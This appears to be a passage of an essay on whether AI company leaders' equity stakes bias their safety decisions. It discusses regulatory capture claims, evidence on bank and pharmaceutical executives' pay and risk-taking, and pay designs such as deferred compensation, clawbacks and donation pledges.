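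A rule can protect both the public and a market leader. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes, with support from public health groups and Philip Morris, which sold about half of US cigarettes. Smaller rivals called the law the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its limits on advertising would make it harder for them to win customers from the leading brand.

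Sacks's objection is strongest against a law that covers every model. A law covering only companies that spent, say, over $1 billion on training would cost small startups almost nothing directly. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. Exempting those models would be fairer to startups but would leave their risks unaddressed.

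The effect of a speed limit on competition depends on how Congress writes it. A leading company that wanted mainly to protect its position would prefer a rule that made every company wait 90 days before using a much stronger model in its research, because that would preserve its lead. If only the leader had to wait, its rivals could catch up, but that rule might be hard to enforce and could bring several rivals to the frontier at once.

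In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that a draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. That high threshold would spare most small companies, but also protect Anthropic from most delays.

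Other evidence favours Anthropic. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. A company that wanted only light, uniform rules would be unlikely to insist on that. In September Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their calls were a bid for regulatory capture. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, and Constantin reports that several of its most senior capabilities leads are among the staff moving to safety work. These steps are small, but they put Anthropic at some disadvantage without burdening startups.

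Sacks has interests of his own, as a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups. He could still be right about fixed costs, just as Amodei could be right about the danger despite his stock. Congress could avoid judging anyone's sincerity by asking whether a rule would still be worth having if its supporters cared only about money.

### What equity did to risk in banks and other companies

Banks are a useful comparison because their failures also hurt people who don't own their shares. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, by Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011), examined 95 American banks between July 2007 and the end of 2008. Before the crisis, the typical chief executive held stock and options in their bank worth about eight times their annual pay. Banks whose chief executives had stronger financial incentives to serve shareholders did no better in the crisis, and there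 was some evidence that they did worse.

The chief executives mostly kept their shares as prices collapsed. Their average loss was around $30 million, and the median was closer to $5 million. They presumably would have sold if they had seen the crisis coming. Their equity gave them a strong reason to avoid disaster, but it didn't help them recognise one. A founder with $20 billion of stock could likewise mistake a dangerous model for a safe one.

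Some bank executives came out ahead even though their banks collapsed. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) found in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman Brothers together took out about $2.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, much more than their holdings had been worth at the start. If AI leaders can sell shares steadily while risks build up, a large remaining stake may deter them less than it seems to.

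Stock options can encourage gambling more directly, because their holders share the gains but not all of the losses. Suppose a release is equally likely to raise a $100 share to $150 or cut it to $50. A shareholder gains or loses $50. Someone with an option to buy at $100 gains $50 if the price rises, but doesn't use the option if it falls. Anthropic employees' options let them buy at $2.91 on average, so they lose almost as much as shareholders when the price falls. These older options therefore give them little extra reason to gamble, but new options priced near today's share price would give them more.

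In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?* (2017), Kelly Shue and Richard Townsend studied option grants to chief executives that were unusually large only because of the timing of multi-year pay plans. They found that 10% more new options made a company's share price 2.8% to 4.2% more volatile, largely because the company borrowed more. This is good evidence that options cause risk-taking, but debt is a different kind of risk from an unsafe product.

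Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak (2015) studied a subject closer to AI safety, product recalls at companies regulated by the FDA. In *Throwing Caution to the Wind*, they report more recalls at companies that paid their chief executives more heavily in options. The link was weaker for chief executives who had founded their companies, which is mildly encouraging for Anthropic. But riskier companies may choose to pay more in options. A medicine is also usually much easier to recall than an AI model that someone has stolen or copied.

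### Could companies pay people differently?

A company could hold back part of its leaders' pay for several years and cancel it if they broke safety rules. Suppose an executive owns a fraction a of the company, which saves g by skipping a test. If D is the deferred pay and q is the chance of losing it, the executive has no financial reason to skip the test when

a × g ≤ q × D

An executive who owns 2% of the company gains $20 million if it saves $1 billion. With a 20% chance of getting caught, $100 million of deferred pay is enough to deter them. That is 0.5% of what each Anthropic founder holds. But if problems usually come to light after the company has paid out the money, and the chance of getting caught in time falls to 2%, the company would need to hold back $1 billion.

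Deferring pay is expensive, because people value money less if they have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a company would have to promise $1.61 in five years to replace $1 today. Britain used to make its most senior bankers wait about seven years for parts of their bonuses, but cut the minimum to four in 2025 to help its banks compete for staff. AI companies compete at least as fiercely for researchers, so a rule that covered every company would be easier to sustain than one company's policy.

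Holding back shares also gives leaders more reason to protect the share price. Deferred cash avoids this because its value doesn't rise with the share price. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal (2015) found that banks whose chief executives had large pensions and deferred pay compared with their equity were less likely to default in the financial crisis and performed better. However, cautious executives may simply have preferred that kind of pay.

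A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already awarded. After Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the bank's board took back or cancelled about $136 million of pay for two senior executives. The board acted only after regulators had exposed the scandal, so the threat of a clawback had evidently not been enough to prevent the misconduct. Companies listed in the United States, now including Anthropic, must recover some executive bonuses after accounting errors, but no similar rule covers unsafe AI releases.

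OpenAI's exit agreements, which let it cancel critics' vested equity, show how a company can abuse clawbacks. A safety clawback would therefore need a narrow list of violations and an independent body to decide each case, and it should never penalize anyone for raising a concern.

Companies could also pay the people who approve releases a salary and no stock. Paying 50 people $2 million a year each to make up for the lost equity would cost $100 million a year, about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue. Recruiting might still be hard while colleagues make tens of millions from their shares. Staff without stock would also depend on the company for their careers, and Altman's example shows that a leader without equity isn't necessarily cautious. A salary-only post would probably help most if someone outside management controlled the salary and decided whether to renew the appointment.

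Pledges to give wealth away reduce a leader's financial interest by less than their size suggests. Anthropic's founders have promised to donate 80% of their equity. If a founder values a donated dollar at v compared with a dollar they keep, the fraction of their stake that still matters to them is

0.2 + 0.8 × v

If v is 0.5, they care about the share price as much as someone who holds 60% as much stock and has made no pledge. If they value charity as highly as their own spending, the pledge doesn't change how much they care about the share price. They could even persuade themselves that a risky release is justified because the profits would save lives.

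Founders could do more by transferring the pledged shares now to independent charities that would sell them gradually and buy other investments. Funding for the causes they care about would then no longer depend on Anthropic's next release. The founders would keep control of the company but give up any later rise in the value of the donated stock. Sales on that scale could also push down the price for employees waiting to sell their own shares.
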